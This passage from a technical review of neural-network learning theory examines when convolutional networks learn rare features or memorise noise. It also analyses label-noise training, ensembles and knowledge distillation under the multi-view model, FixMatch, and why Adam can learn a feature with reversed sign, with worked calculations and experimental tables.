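Related proofs require an even larger d. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues need d to exceed roughly C⁴n⁴, which is 10^20 for 10,000 images and ten filters. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025), another analysis of small convolutional networks, requires d to exceed n⁴. It also requires the noise length to be below about n^(1/q), on the learning side of the same boundary. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) studies ordinary gradient descent on the other side, where the noise is at least n^(1/q) times as long as the signal. It uses this case as a baseline for a training method that protects the privacy of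 the training data.

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) avoid the requirement by letting n and d grow in proportion. They derive a threshold for n/d that determines when a class of two-layer networks learns the few hidden directions on which the labels depend. In their analysis, gradient descent first learns directions in which the loss is steep, and later those in which it curves downwards. However, the number of neurons stays fixed and the data model is different. The result concerns whether a network finds the relevant directions at all, and does not compare common features with rare ones.

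*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a more general account of order and timing for two-layer networks with small initial weights. Training alternates between long plateaus, during which dormant neurons slowly align with something useful, and sudden drops in the loss when one of them becomes active. Each drop corresponds to a new feature. The growth law also has a long period of little change followed by a rapid rise, which suggests that this part of the argument does not depend on the details of the patch model.

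### Stopping time, filters and overlapping features

Theorem 3 covers training only until the network has fitted the training set. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still learn the rare features with longer training, although they expect the gradients to stay small.

A rough calculation for the example with 10,000 images suggests that they are right, except near the cutoff. Raising the margins of the memorised images to 10 would take almost 600 times as long as memorising them did, because the loss factors keep shrinking. Over that period, the rare features would receive only about half as much push as they had already received. The effective cutoff would fall from about 1.3% to 0.9%, so the network would learn the 1% feature after all, but not the 0.5% one. For their simpler case, Cao and colleagues prove that when the network mainly fits the noise, the signal stays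 near its starting size even as the training loss falls to any chosen level.

Shen and colleagues use a small number of filters mainly for convenience. They track only the filter that responds most strongly to each feature or noise vector, so the others must be few enough that this one dominates the output. With many more filters, they would have to track all of them and divide the output by C, the number of filters. Cao and colleagues divide the output this way and find the same boundary.

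The orthogonality assumption matters more for real images. Left-facing and right-facing cows share hide, colour and leg shape. If the patches for the two views have an inner product of 0.3, a filter that has learned the common view already responds to the rare one with a value of 0.3, thirty times a starting value of 0.01. Under the growth law, only the last, fast stretch of growth would remain. The cutoff is therefore likely to be too pessimistic for similar views and most relevant for views with little in common.

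Two views that look alike to a person can be unrelated for the network. Shen and colleagues tested this on artificial images of 15 pixels, each with three colour values. One pixel contained the feature and the others contained Gaussian noise, so the "views" were the same feature in 15 different places. They trained a small convolutional network on a balanced set of images, and then on the same set plus extra images that all had the feature at the third pixel. The extra images consistently failed to improve accuracy on balanced test images, and sometimes reduced it, unless the noise was very strong. The network had ordinary ReLUs and each image had only 45 numbers, so this result does not depend on the theorem's assumptions.

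It also goes beyond what the cutoff predicts. Extra images of a common view leave the number of images with each rare view unchanged, and they slow learning and memorising by the same factor, so under the rule of σ^q images they should neither help nor harm.

### The choice of activation

The cutoff also depends heavily on q. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, compare the boundaries for different activations when every image contains the same feature. The table converts these boundaries into the noise length at which memorising begins to outpace feature learning, for 10,000 images and ten billion entries per patch, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

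| Activation for positive inputs | Boundary | Noise length σ |
|---|---|---|
| z⁴ | σ⁴ = n | 10 |
| z³ | σ³ = n | 22 |
| z² | σ² = n | 100 |
| z (ordinary ReLU) | σ² = √(nd) | about 3,200 |

A network starts to memorise at lower noise when its activation damps weak responses more strongly. With the ordinary ReLU, the noise level at which memorising starts rises with the dimension, whereas one would expect it to fall if high dimension simply made memorising easier.

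Linear classifiers behave as in the last row. Shen and colleagues consider one whose only filter is the average of all training patches, each multiplied by its image's label. It learns every feature with a frequency above σ²/√(nd). For the example with σ = 5 and ten billion entries, this is 0.00025%, far less than one image in 10,000. The filter contains each feature in proportion to its frequency, and even a tiny component with the right sign is enough to classify an image correctly if the filter's response to fresh noise is smaller. Shen and colleagues stress that they designed this classifier for their data and that it may not be meaningful for other data. It also fails once feature noise is strong enough. Still, the comparison shows that damping protects the network from many faint patches but raises the number of examples needed to learn a rare feature.

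This is the most serious limit on applying the cutoff to practical networks, most of which use activations closer to the ordinary ReLU. Huang and colleagues defend the squared ReLU by arguing that it imitates a ReLU network in which both layers learn, since the output then depends on a product of two trained weights. If they are right, the σ² row would be more realistic, and a feature in the example with σ = 5 would need about 25 images rather than 125.

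### Flipping labels during training

If memorising outpaces feature learning because fitted images stop contributing to training, one remedy is to prevent the network from fitting them completely. Huang and colleagues study label-noise gradient descent, which flips each training label with a small probability, independently at every step. They use the two-patch images of Cao and colleagues, a squared ReLU activation, and a signal-to-noise ratio below about 1/√n, which favours fitting the noise over learning the signal.

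Under these conditions they prove opposite outcomes for the two methods:

- Ordinary gradient descent reduces the training loss to any chosen level, but its test error stays at 0.24 or more.
- Label-noise gradient descent never reduces the training loss below a constant, but its test error is at most 2e^(−cd/n²) for some constant c, which is close to zero when d is far above n².

In both methods, signal and noise first grow exponentially, with noise ahead. The methods differ once the network has memorised the images. When a memorised image's label flips, the network is wrong by a wide margin, so the loss factor is close to 1 and the step pushes the memorised response back down. A correct label pushes it up again, but only weakly, so the noise responses fluctuate around a constant level. Each noise response depends on the flips of a single image. Because the signal appears in all images, the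 effects of their flips on it largely average out. Huang and colleagues prove that the signal continues to grow exponentially until it determines the network's answers.

The remedy takes about 1/(n × SNR²) times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent takes to fit the training set, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. This factor grows as the signal gets weaker.

The proof still assumes that d is at least of order n², but an experiment suggests that the effect does not need this. The experiment used 200 training images and 2,000 entries per patch, so d was only a twentieth of n². Ordinary gradient descent drove the training loss almost to zero but did poorly on test images. With label flips at a probability of 10%, the training loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a standard deep network, on part of the CIFAR-10 photograph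 collection after adding noise to the fine detail in the pictures. Label flips improved test accuracy there too, and the advantage grew with the noise.

The label flips have to be redrawn at every step. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses labels that are wrong from the start and stay wrong, and finds that training then has two stages. With correct labels, signal learning stays ahead of memorising throughout. The network can memorise a permanent error, but a new flip conflicts with what it memorised a moment earlier.

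Huang and colleagues analyse images that all contain the same feature, so their analysis does not show whether label flips would let the network learn a feature that it would otherwise miss, if that feature appears in only 1% of images. The flips would have to average out over those images alone (100 in the running example), when the network had already learned the common features.

### When memorising helps

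In Theorem 3, memorising an image does not help the network classify new ones, because the image's noise is unrelated to its class. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* disputes this premise. It argues that large networks rarely overfit as harmfully as the two-patch theorems predict, and that experiments have found that memorising helps with unusual images. It proposes that this is because noise is distributed differently in each class.

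The main theorem there uses the ordinary ReLU and allows several classes of unequal size. It gives an upper bound on the test error for unusual images of a class, and this bound falls exponentially as a ratio grows. The numerator is the number of training images in that class times a measure of how much the class's noise overlaps with itself. The denominator is the number of training images in another class times the overlap between the two classes' noise. If all classes have the same size and the same noise, the ratio is 1 and memorising gives no particular advantage. If the noise of the classes differs enough in shape, what the network memorises from one unusual image helps it classify others of the same class. The bound gets worse when the other class has more training images, because that class's memorised noise then dominates.

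*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which new inputs combine several rare features. Even if each rare feature occurred in only one training example, the error caused by noisy labels stays proportional to the strength of the noise. In that paper, "memorising" includes retaining the rare feature itself, which the network of Theorem 3 fails to do.

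These results are compatible with the cutoff because they involve memorised patches with different contents. A memorised photograph of a left-facing cow may include a horn or a patch of hide that recurs in other photographs, and the network can use that feature. Pure Gaussian noise never recurs, so the loss in Theorem 3 is a worst case for the images below the cutoff.

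## How wrong-class features decide images that lack the learned feature

If a network has only memorised the training images that show a rare view of a car, a new photograph with that view gets a score near zero for "car", and a modest feature of another class can give that class a higher score. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, these errors come from such off-class features rather than from the much fainter feature noise.

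### A toy case with four features

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the effect with two classes. Features v1 and v2 belong to class 1, and v3 and v4 to class 2. Of the class-1 images, 80% contain both v1 and v2 at weight 1, 10% contain v1 but not v2, and 10% contain v2 but not v1. Every class-1 image also contains either v3 or v4 at weight 0.1. Class-2 images follow the same pattern with the roles exchanged.

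Suppose the network has learned v1 and v3, but not v2 or v4. The table shows its scores on class-1 images if v3 and v4 appear equally often and the activation leaves the weights unchanged.

| Features in the image | Share of class-1 images | Class-1 score | Class-2 score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2, with faint v3 or v4 | 80% | 1 | 0.1 or 0 | Right |
| v1, with faint v3 or v4 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 or 0 | Right |
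| v2, with faint v3 | 5% | 0 | 0.1 | Wrong |
| v2, with faint v4 | 5% | About 0 | About 0 | Undecided |

Suppose an image contains the class-1 feature v2 at ten times the weight of the class-2 feature v3. The network responds only to v3, so it predicts class 2. If v4 replaces v3, the network has learned neither feature in the image, so both scores are close to zero and small remnants of the random initial weights determine the prediction.

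Allen-Zhu and Li give the test accuracy as 90%, which counts every image without a learned feature as an error. If the network guessed at random on the undecided images, the accuracy would be 92.5%. It could approach 95%, because the leftover response to v2 at weight 1 should usually exceed the leftover response to v4 at weight 0.1. So 90% is slightly too low for two classes. It better describes the full model with k classes, where an image usually contains several off-class features and the network has probably learned at least one of them.

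*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) reuses the toy case with 60% multi-view images and no wrong-class features, so a network that has not learned the view visible in an image classifies it no better than chance.

### Theorem 1 and the choice of view

In the full model, μ is the share of single-view images. By Theorem 1, for sufficiently large k, gradient descent reaches perfect training accuracy with high probability, while the test error lies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. The network classifies nearly all multi-view images correctly and gets about half of the single-view images wrong. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) starts from this accuracy of nearly 50% on single-view images.

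The error range is narrow even though networks trained from different random starts learn different views. Real networks show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Allen-Zhu and Li found that accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points across random starts.

The random initial weights determine which view the network learns, because the growth law turns a small lead at the start into a large one. Once the network has learned the leading view, the multi-view images almost stop contributing to training.

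Only the single-view images that show the other view still push the network to learn it. In the example values for 100 classes, the training set has about 250 single-view images, or between one and two for each view of each class. These are too few for the network to learn the view from them, so it memorises the images instead.

The two views need not be equally strong. Let A₁ and A₂ be the largest starting inner products with each view, and let S₁ and S₂ be the averages, over multi-view training images, of the view's strength in each patch raised to the power q and summed. Apart from a small margin, the network learns the first view if

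A₁ > A₂ (S₂ / S₁)^(1/(q−2)).

Suppose wheels have a strength of 1.2 and headlights a strength of 1, each in a single patch. For q = 4, the network learns headlights first only if their best filter starts about 44% ahead of the best filter for wheels. With 100 filters per class, a rough calculation puts the chance of this at about 6%. Allen-Zhu and Li's result for ensembles depends on their proof that the weaker view always has some chance of being learned first, and that this chance shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the number of filters.

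### How many classes the theorem needs

A single-view image still shows its other view at the small strength ρ. If the network has learned that faint view, it gives the right class some score. An off-class feature then causes an error only if it raises a wrong class's score above the right one's.

Late in training, the score of class i is approximately

Φᵢ₁Zᵢ₁ + Φᵢ₂Zᵢ₂,

where Zᵢ₁ and Zᵢ₂ are the total strengths of the class's two views in the image, and Φᵢ₁ and Φᵢ₂ are the summed responses of its filters to those views. Suppose the network has learned wheels but not headlights, and a car picture shows headlights at strength 1 and wheels at strength ρ. The car score is about Φρ. If the picture also contains a learned cat feature of strength Γ, the cat score is about ΦΓ, assuming that the network responds equally strongly to both learned features. The network therefore answers "cat" only if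 Γ is larger than ρ.

In single-view images, Γ is 1 divided by some power of log k, while ρ is a negative power of k. So ρ falls below Γ once k is large enough, but the k required can be very large. The table gives the number of classes at which this happens for two choices of Γ, ignoring constants.

| Strength of the faint view, ρ | ρ at 100 classes | Classes needed if Γ = 1/log k | Classes needed if Γ = 1/(log k)⁵ |
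|---|---|---|---|
| k^−0.01, main text | 0.95 | 10^281 | 10^1810 |
| k^−0.2, example in the appendix | 0.40 | 330,000 | 10^52 |
| k^−1/3, smallest value allowed for q = 4 | 0.22 | 93 | 10^27 |

With the main text's ρ and 100 classes, the faint wheels have a strength of 0.95, while a Γ of 1/log k is only 0.22. The wheels would easily outweigh the wrong-class features, and the predicted errors would not occur. The appendix allows a much smaller ρ, which lowers the threshold to 93 classes in the most favourable case, but another condition then limits the training set to fewer than one single-view image per class.

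The last column is closer to what the proof uses. One step multiplies Γ by a number of filters that may be as large as a constant times (log k)⁵, and requires the product to stay bounded. This requirement is probably a weakness of the proof technique, since far fewer filters are likely to matter in practice.

The proof cannot set ρ to zero, because the network memorises single-view images through the patches that contain the faint view. A filter that has learned the view already responds to those patches, so it also absorbs their random noise. The bound on memorisation time grows as 1/ρ^(q−1), so ρ has a lower limit.

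The error also depends on the number of off-class features. Each appears in an image with probability s/k, and the network learns about one view per class, so an image contains about s learned off-class features on average. The chance that it contains none is about e^(−s). The main text allows s = 1, which makes this chance 37%. The network would classify those images correctly from the faint view, and the error would be about 0.32μ, well below the range in Theorem 1. The appendix avoids this by requiring s to be at least a power of log k. If that power is 1, s can meet both this requirement and the upper limit of k^0.2 only when there are more than about 330,000 classes.

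Theorem 1 therefore gives no estimate of the error on a benchmark with 100 or 1,000 classes, but the mechanism does not need many classes. If a car faces the camera and its wheels are hidden, ρ is zero for that photograph, and any learned wrong-class feature is strong enough to decide the prediction.

### How the same features teach a missing view

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. In the toy case, about half of the networks learn v1 and the other half learn v2. On an image with v2 and faint v3, the average class-1 score is about 0.5 and the average class-2 score is about 0.05, so the ensemble answers correctly.

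If both views are equally likely, all L networks in an ensemble miss a given view with probability 2^(−L). The expected error is then about μ/2^L, provided the networks that learned the view outweigh the off-class responses of the others. Ten networks would bring the error to about 0.001μ. Theorem 2 proves an error of at most 0.001μ for an ensemble whose size grows as a power of log k (the paper's introduction gives the looser figure of 0.01μ). Unequal views require more networks. If each network has a 6% chance of learning the weaker view, an ensemble of ten has a 46% chance of including at least one that learned it.

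Knowledge distillation trains a new network, the student, to match the ensemble's outputs on the same training images. These outputs are called soft labels because they give every class a share instead of selecting one. On a class-1 image with v1, v2 and faint v3, the ensemble's scores for classes 1 and 2 are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that has learned v1 and v4 classifies this image correctly but gives class 2 a score of zero, so it has to respond to v3 to match the ensemble.

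The true label gives no such incentive, because it penalises any score for class 2 and stops affecting training once the network is confident. The soft labels also provide many more useful examples. In the toy case, v3 appears faintly in half of the class-1 images, while only a tenth of the class-2 images contain v3 without v4.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove in Theorem 3 that distillation reduces the student's error to at most 0.001μ. Their procedure softens the outputs so that small scores remain visible, and it raises a class's score only when the student gives it a smaller share than the ensemble does. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the training steps.

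Theorem 4 covers self-distillation, in which the teacher is a single network of the same design. Two networks start from independent random weights and learn from the true labels. The first then continues training to match the second, so it keeps the views it has learned and adds its teacher's. If both views are equally strong, this leaves about a quarter of the views unlearned, and the theorem bounds the error at 0.26μ. By the same counting, a second round with a fresh student would bring the error to μ/8 and a third to μ/16. These shrinking gains fit Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with repeated self-distillation, in which accuracy improved only slightly after the first round.

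### Accuracy on CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these methods on several versions of the ResNet image network. Each ensemble averaged ten networks.

| Network | Single | Ensemble | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 79.23% | 79.07% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.81% | 83.56% |

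Distilled networks gain more than self-distilled ones, as the theorems predict, but the sizes of the gains match less well. In theory, a distilled network keeps nearly all of the ensemble's gain and a self-distilled one keeps about half. In experiments, ResNet-28-10 kept 72% when distilled and 64% when self-distilled, while ResNet-34 kept only 40% and 29%.

As a control, Allen-Zhu and Li trained four copies of ResNet-28-10 jointly as one large network. It reached only 81.83%, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. They also tested kernel models, whose features do not change during training. For one type of kernel model, the best single model reached 31.90% and an ensemble reached 38.32%, but a model distilled from the ensemble reached only 31.38%. Averaging improved both kinds of model, but distillation transferred the gain to a single model only when the networks learned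 their own features.

A further experiment averaged ten ResNet-28-10 networks that had each been distilled from the ensemble. Individually, they had a mean accuracy of 83.75%, and together they reached 84.87%, a gain of 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.2 for ordinary networks. We would expect this smaller gain if most of the distilled networks had learned most of the same views.

These figures don't show which images changed from wrong to right, or which features decided them. They also limit how much the mechanism can explain. In the theorem, nearly all test errors come from missing views. But a single ResNet-28-10 misclassifies 18.5% of test images, and the ensemble still misclassifies 15.3%. If the ensemble had collected all the views, missing views would account for only about a sixth of the single network's errors.

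### Other explanations of distillation

Distillation could also help by speeding up training, even if the student learns nothing new. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) analyses two simple models in which a distilled student reaches the same solution as one trained on the true labels, but faster. In the first, a generalised linear model, the teacher replaces each random label with its expected value. This removes some of the randomness from the training steps, and the advantage grows with the variance of the labels.

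This account does not easily apply to the CIFAR-100 results. The linear model has a single best solution, so random initial weights cannot lead it to learn different views. The advantage also disappears when the image almost determines the label, and Allen-Zhu and Li describe CIFAR-100 as having essentially no label noise.

Xie and colleagues also cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found in an experiment that with enough data, a student of the best available teacher does no better than the same network trained directly on the true labels. The multi-view theory is compatible with this finding. Its proof limits the number of single-view training images, and with many more of them the network could learn both views from the true labels, so distillation would add nothing.

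In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained 20 small networks on CIFAR-100 from the true labels, 20 networks of the same design as students, and 20 larger ones as teachers. They extracted the main patterns of activity in each network's second-to-last layer and grouped similar patterns across networks into "features". The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while the small networks trained on true labels shared only 96. This supports the idea that soft labels pass on features.

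However, the students used only about 60 features per image, compared with 71 for the ordinary networks. This appears to contradict a theory in which students learn more views, but Kang and Kim counted a feature as used if any of the 20 networks in a group used it for that image. A group can therefore score higher because its networks learned different views, even if each network learned fewer. Some of the additional features may also be memorised details, since many appeared in only a few images. The teachers were single networks, not ensembles, so the experiment does not test Theorem 3 directly.

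### Learning the missing view from unlabelled images

Like soft labels, FixMatch can teach a network a missing view. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study this method, which trains on few labelled and many unlabelled images, in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*. The network first classifies a mildly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If it assigns a high enough probability to its predicted class, for example 95%, that class becomes the label for a strongly altered copy, and the network trains on that copy.

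With the data model of Allen-Zhu and Li, this training has two phases:

1. The network relies mainly on the labelled images and learns one view per class, as in ordinary training.
2. It can now label the unlabelled multi-view images correctly. The strong alteration sometimes removes the learned view, which leaves an image with the correct label and only the missing view. Enough of these images accumulate for the network to learn that view too.

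Li and colleagues prove that the network eventually classifies almost all single-view and multi-view test images correctly. The confidence threshold is important because the network still misclassifies some unlabelled images in the second phase. If an image lacks the learned view, a feature from the wrong class may get the highest score, but that score is low, so the network's confidence stays below the threshold and FixMatch ignores the image.

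The proof makes two favourable assumptions. The first is that unlabelled images outnumber labelled ones by a factor that grows as a power of k. The second is that altering a multi-view image either removes one of the two views and nothing else, or keeps both views and blanks out all the other patches. Real alterations, such as covering a random square, are not that precise.

FixMatch improved accuracy substantially on CIFAR-100, but most of the gain depended on the extra images. The last column shows the results when Li and colleagues used only the labelled images, without their labels, as its unlabelled set.

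| Labelled images | Ordinary training | FixMatch, all training images | FixMatch, labelled images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11.5% | 55.2% | 18.6% |
| 2,500 | 40.5% | 71.4% | 47.2% |
| 10,000 | 63.8% | 77.3% | 67.9% |

The theory predicts that FixMatch needs many unlabelled images, but more images could also help for other reasons. Li and colleagues ran a more specific test by varying the size of the square that hides part of each image. A larger square is more likely to hide a learned view. With 400 labels, accuracy was 48.65% with a square 4 pixels wide and 55.23% with one 16 pixels wide. They then placed the square over the region that contributed most to the network's answer, which raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the small square but only 0.6 for the large one. The difference fits their explanation, since a large random square on a 32-by-32-pixel image often covers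 that region anyway.

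## How Adam can learn a feature with the wrong sign

Under gradient descent, a suitable nonlinear network learns the core features despite feature noise. Zou and colleagues changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With Adam, the network still fits every training image, but it learns the core feature with the wrong sign, so it mistakes new images of one class for the other.

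Zou and colleagues use images with a feature patch yv and a noise patch, each with d entries, where only the first entry of v is nonzero. The noise patch combines the feature noise −αyv with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ in s other entries, chosen at random. They think of these patches as the output of an intermediate layer, where most entries are usually zero. The network has separate filters for the two classes, and its activation is z^q for positive z and zero otherwise, with q at least 3.

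The simulation uses d = 1,000, n = 200, s = 100, τ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and q = 3. With these values, the random noise in a patch has length about 1, the same as the feature.

### Steps of equal size

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

u ← β₂u + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight by −ηm/√u, where η is the step size. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The standard version also corrects both averages for starting at zero, so on the first step m equals g and √u equals |g|. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that the first update therefore has size exactly η, in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of the gradient. The same holds approximately for later updates, as long as the gradient changes slowly. Zou and colleagues prove that, up to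 constant factors, Adam behaves like this "sign descent" on every weight whose gradient is not tiny.

The gradients for v and for the noise differ greatly in size. All n images contribute to the gradient for the first entry, but if the noise patches of different images share no other entries, only one image contributes to each noise entry. Gradient descent preserves this difference. In the simulation, the growth rate of a noise response has a factor of sτ²/n = 1/200, while the feature's has a factor of 1, so the network learns v long before it memorises anything. Sign descent moves every entry by η, whatever the size of its gradient.

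A filter's response to a patch then grows in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of the patch's entries, because every active entry pushes the response in the same direction. This sum is 1 for v and about 0.8sτ for the noise patch, or about 8 in the simulation, where the noise patch has 100 active entries. The response to the noise therefore grows about eight times as fast as the response to the feature, although the two patches have the same length.

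### How the sign reverses

Take a filter of class +1, and let A be its response to v and B its response to the noise patch of a class +1 training image. The feature patch pushes the filter towards v with a strength proportional to the slope σ′(A). The noise patch contains −αv, so it pushes the filter towards −v with a strength proportional to ασ′(B). The direction of the gradient along v depends on the difference,

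σ′(A) − ασ′(B).

At first this is positive, because α is small and the two responses are about equal. But B grows faster, and once ασ′(B) exceeds σ′(A), every further step moves the filter towards −v. For the cubic activation the slope is 3z², so the reversal begins when 0.2B² exceeds A², or when B is more than about 2.2 times A.

The table follows a filter that starts with both responses at 0.01, using the simulation's step size of 0.00005. It assumes that noise patches do not overlap.

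| Step | Response to v (A) | Response to the noise (B) | Direction of the next step along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | Towards v |
| 43 | 0.012 | 0.027 | Turning point |
| 286 | 0 | 0.12 | Towards −v |
| 1,000 | −0.036 | 0.41 | Towards −v |

At step 286, twenty filters with a noise response of 0.12 would give a total output of only about 0.04, so the filter has lost the feature before the network has fitted the training images. The reversed response cannot grow without limit, because images of class −1 have −v as their feature patch, and training on them weakens a class +1 filter's response to −v.

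On a training image, the response to memorised noise outweighs the error from the reversed feature. A new image has different noise, so memorisation no longer corrects the error. Suppose the new image belongs to class +1, the filters of both classes have learned the reversed feature with strength a, and the response to the fresh noise is negligible. A class −1 filter points along v, so its response to the feature patch is a, which contributes a³ to the class −1 score. A class +1 filter gives zero on the feature patch and responds only to the feature noise −0.2v. That response is 0.2a, which contributes 0.008a³ to the class +1 score. The network therefore predicts the wrong class, with a score 125 times that of the correct class.

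### What the two theorems state

Theorem 4.1 covers training on all images at once, with a small amount of weight decay. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, both optimisers classify every training image correctly after a number of steps polynomial in n. Gradient descent reaches a test error of o(1), which means it goes to zero as n grows. Adam's test error is at least ½ − o(1).

The bound of one half covers two cases. If the network responds much more strongly to the reversed feature than to fresh noise, nearly every prediction is wrong. If it responds much more strongly to the noise, its predictions are effectively random. The theorem does not determine which case occurs, so it guarantees only that Adam does no better than chance.

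Weight decay does not correct the wrong sign because it takes effect too late. Early in training, the gradients from the training images are much larger than the decay term. By the time the network has fitted the images and the decay matters, the filters are close to a local minimum where the network fits the images using their noise, and the decay only moves the filters closer to that minimum. Stronger decay would not help here because the weights would shrink to zero and the network would learn nothing.

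In Theorem 4.2, Zou and colleagues show that the gap disappears for convex objectives, such as the logistic loss of a linear classifier. With any positive amount of weight decay, a convex objective has exactly one minimum. Both optimisers find it, and their test errors differ by at most o(1). Adam's tendency to fit noise therefore does lasting harm only when the objective has several minima and the early steps determine which one Adam reaches.

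The theorem, however, depends on how the weight decay is applied. Zou and colleagues add the penalty to the loss, so both optimisers minimise the same function. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, instead shrinks each weight directly by a fixed fraction at every step, and it does not minimise that function. Without any weight decay, the optimisers can also differ on a linear classifier. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam trained on all images at once always approaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to its largest single weight. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the length of the whole weight vector.

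### The simulation and the AlexNet filters

In the simulation, both optimisers reached zero training error. The network trained with gradient descent classified all 10,000 test images correctly, whereas the one trained with Adam misclassified 88.4% of them. This is much worse than guessing, which shows that the network had learned something about the class and applied it backwards. As predicted, the filters' response to v rose briefly and then fell, while their response to noise kept growing.

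The simulation lies far outside the conditions of the theorem. The proof requires s to be at most √d/(2n²), so that noise patches of different images almost never share entries. With s = 100 and n = 200, this would take more than 60 trillion entries per patch. The simulation has 1,000, so each noise entry is active in about 20 images. These images pull it in different directions, so the noise responses must grow more slowly than in the table above. The proof also requires α to be far below sτ²/n, which is 0.005, while the simulation uses 0.2. The simulation therefore doesn't test the theorem itself, but it suggests that the effect does not need these exact conditions.

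For evidence from a real network, Zou and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep image network, on CIFAR-10 with each optimiser for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). They used weight decay and standard data augmentation but no batch normalisation. Pictures of the first-layer filters look noisier after training with Adam, which they take as a sign that Adam fits more of the noise in the images. Their interpretation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for the theorem. Noisy filters could also result from a different effective strength of weight decay, and the pictures don't show that any feature has the wrong sign.

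### When only some images contain opposed feature noise

Zou and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to data in which the noise patches of some images contain only random noise. The calculation above gives a rough estimate of how common the feature noise must be for a reversal. If the noise responses are about equal across images, the push towards −v depends on the average strength of the feature noise. If one image in twenty contains feature noise at a strength of 0.2, the average is 0.01, and the reversal begins only when B is ten times A. B never reaches that level, because it grows only eight times as fast as A. With the simulation's values, the reversal requires opposed feature noise in at least about 8% of images, and in more if the noise patches overlap.

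If noise patches contain traces of the right class as often as traces of the wrong one, the traces average to zero and nothing reverses the feature. Allen-Zhu and Li's definition of feature noise allows such mixtures. Adam might still memorise the noise before it learns v, but it would then learn v poorly rather than with the wrong sign.

### When the feature is not concentrated in one entry

The proof requires sparse noise mainly to keep the images' noise patches apart. The noise has an advantage because it occupies more entries than the feature does. Suppose v has the same length but is spread evenly over K entries. The absolute values of its entries then sum to √K, and sign descent raises the response to v by √K times η per step. If K is 13 or more, the noise response grows less than 2.2 times as fast as the feature response, and the reversal in the table would not occur. Whether Adam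 fails can therefore depend on the coordinates in which a layer represents a feature, while gradient descent does not depend on them.

In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, Ortega (2026) tested this dependence with a spurious feature. A small ReLU network had to separate the handwritten digit 0 from 1 and 2. A separate block of inputs contained a cue with an agreement rate of p = 0.95. The cue was spread over either 4 or 196 entries, with the same vector length in both cases. Ortega reversed the cue at test time. The table gives the accuracy on these reversed images for networks with the same training loss. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches of images.

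| Training method | Cue on 4 entries | Cue on 196 entries |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, penalty in the loss | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam, penalty in the loss | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |

Networks trained with AdamW relied far more on the cue when it was spread out, consistent with sign-like steps favouring a spread-out patch. Networks trained with sign descent did too when weight decay was also applied directly to the weights. But with Adam and the weight penalty in the loss, the combination that Zou and colleagues analyse, reliance on the cue did not clearly depend on how spread out it was.

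This limits how widely their mechanism applies, though Ortega's experiment, unlike their setting, had no opposed feature noise and used batches of 64 out of 3,000 images. Ortega also links the AdamW result to the weights that AdamW can eventually reach, not to the speed of its first steps. Under certain conditions AdamW confines each weight to a fixed range, and many such weights can add up for a cue that covers many entries. Even a linear model with two features shows this effect, so Theorem 4.2 does not extend to AdamW. The effect was smaller for less reliable cues. At p = 0.9 or 0.8, the methods differed by at most nine percentage points at the same training loss.

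### Small batches prevent the reversal

The assumption that matters most is that each step uses all the training images, whereas in practice each step uses a small batch. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses nearly the same data and network with batches of different sizes.

They prove that Adam and AdamW still fail when a batch contains a constant fraction of the training set. With sufficiently small batches and suitable weight decay, both reach zero training error and a test error of o(1). The simulation, with the same data settings as before, agrees:

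| Optimiser | Test error, batches of 100 | Test error, batches of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 95.45% | 0% |
| AdamW | 54.85% | 0% |

The training error was zero in all four cases. Tang and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs, so the small batches also meant 50 times as many steps.

Batch size matters because Adam moves an entry more slowly on average when its gradient is usually zero. With 200 images and batches of 2, a given image appears once every 100 steps. Suppose only this image's noise uses a certain entry, whose gradient is g when the image appears and zero otherwise. Adam's average gradient m is then about g/100, while u, the average of the squared gradients, is about g²/100, so √u is about g/10. The entry therefore moves about a tenth of η per step on average. The feature v is in every batch, so it still moves at close to full speed. The noise's advantage falls from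 a factor of 8 to 0.8, well below the 2.2 needed for a reversal. With batches of 100, it falls only to about 5.7.

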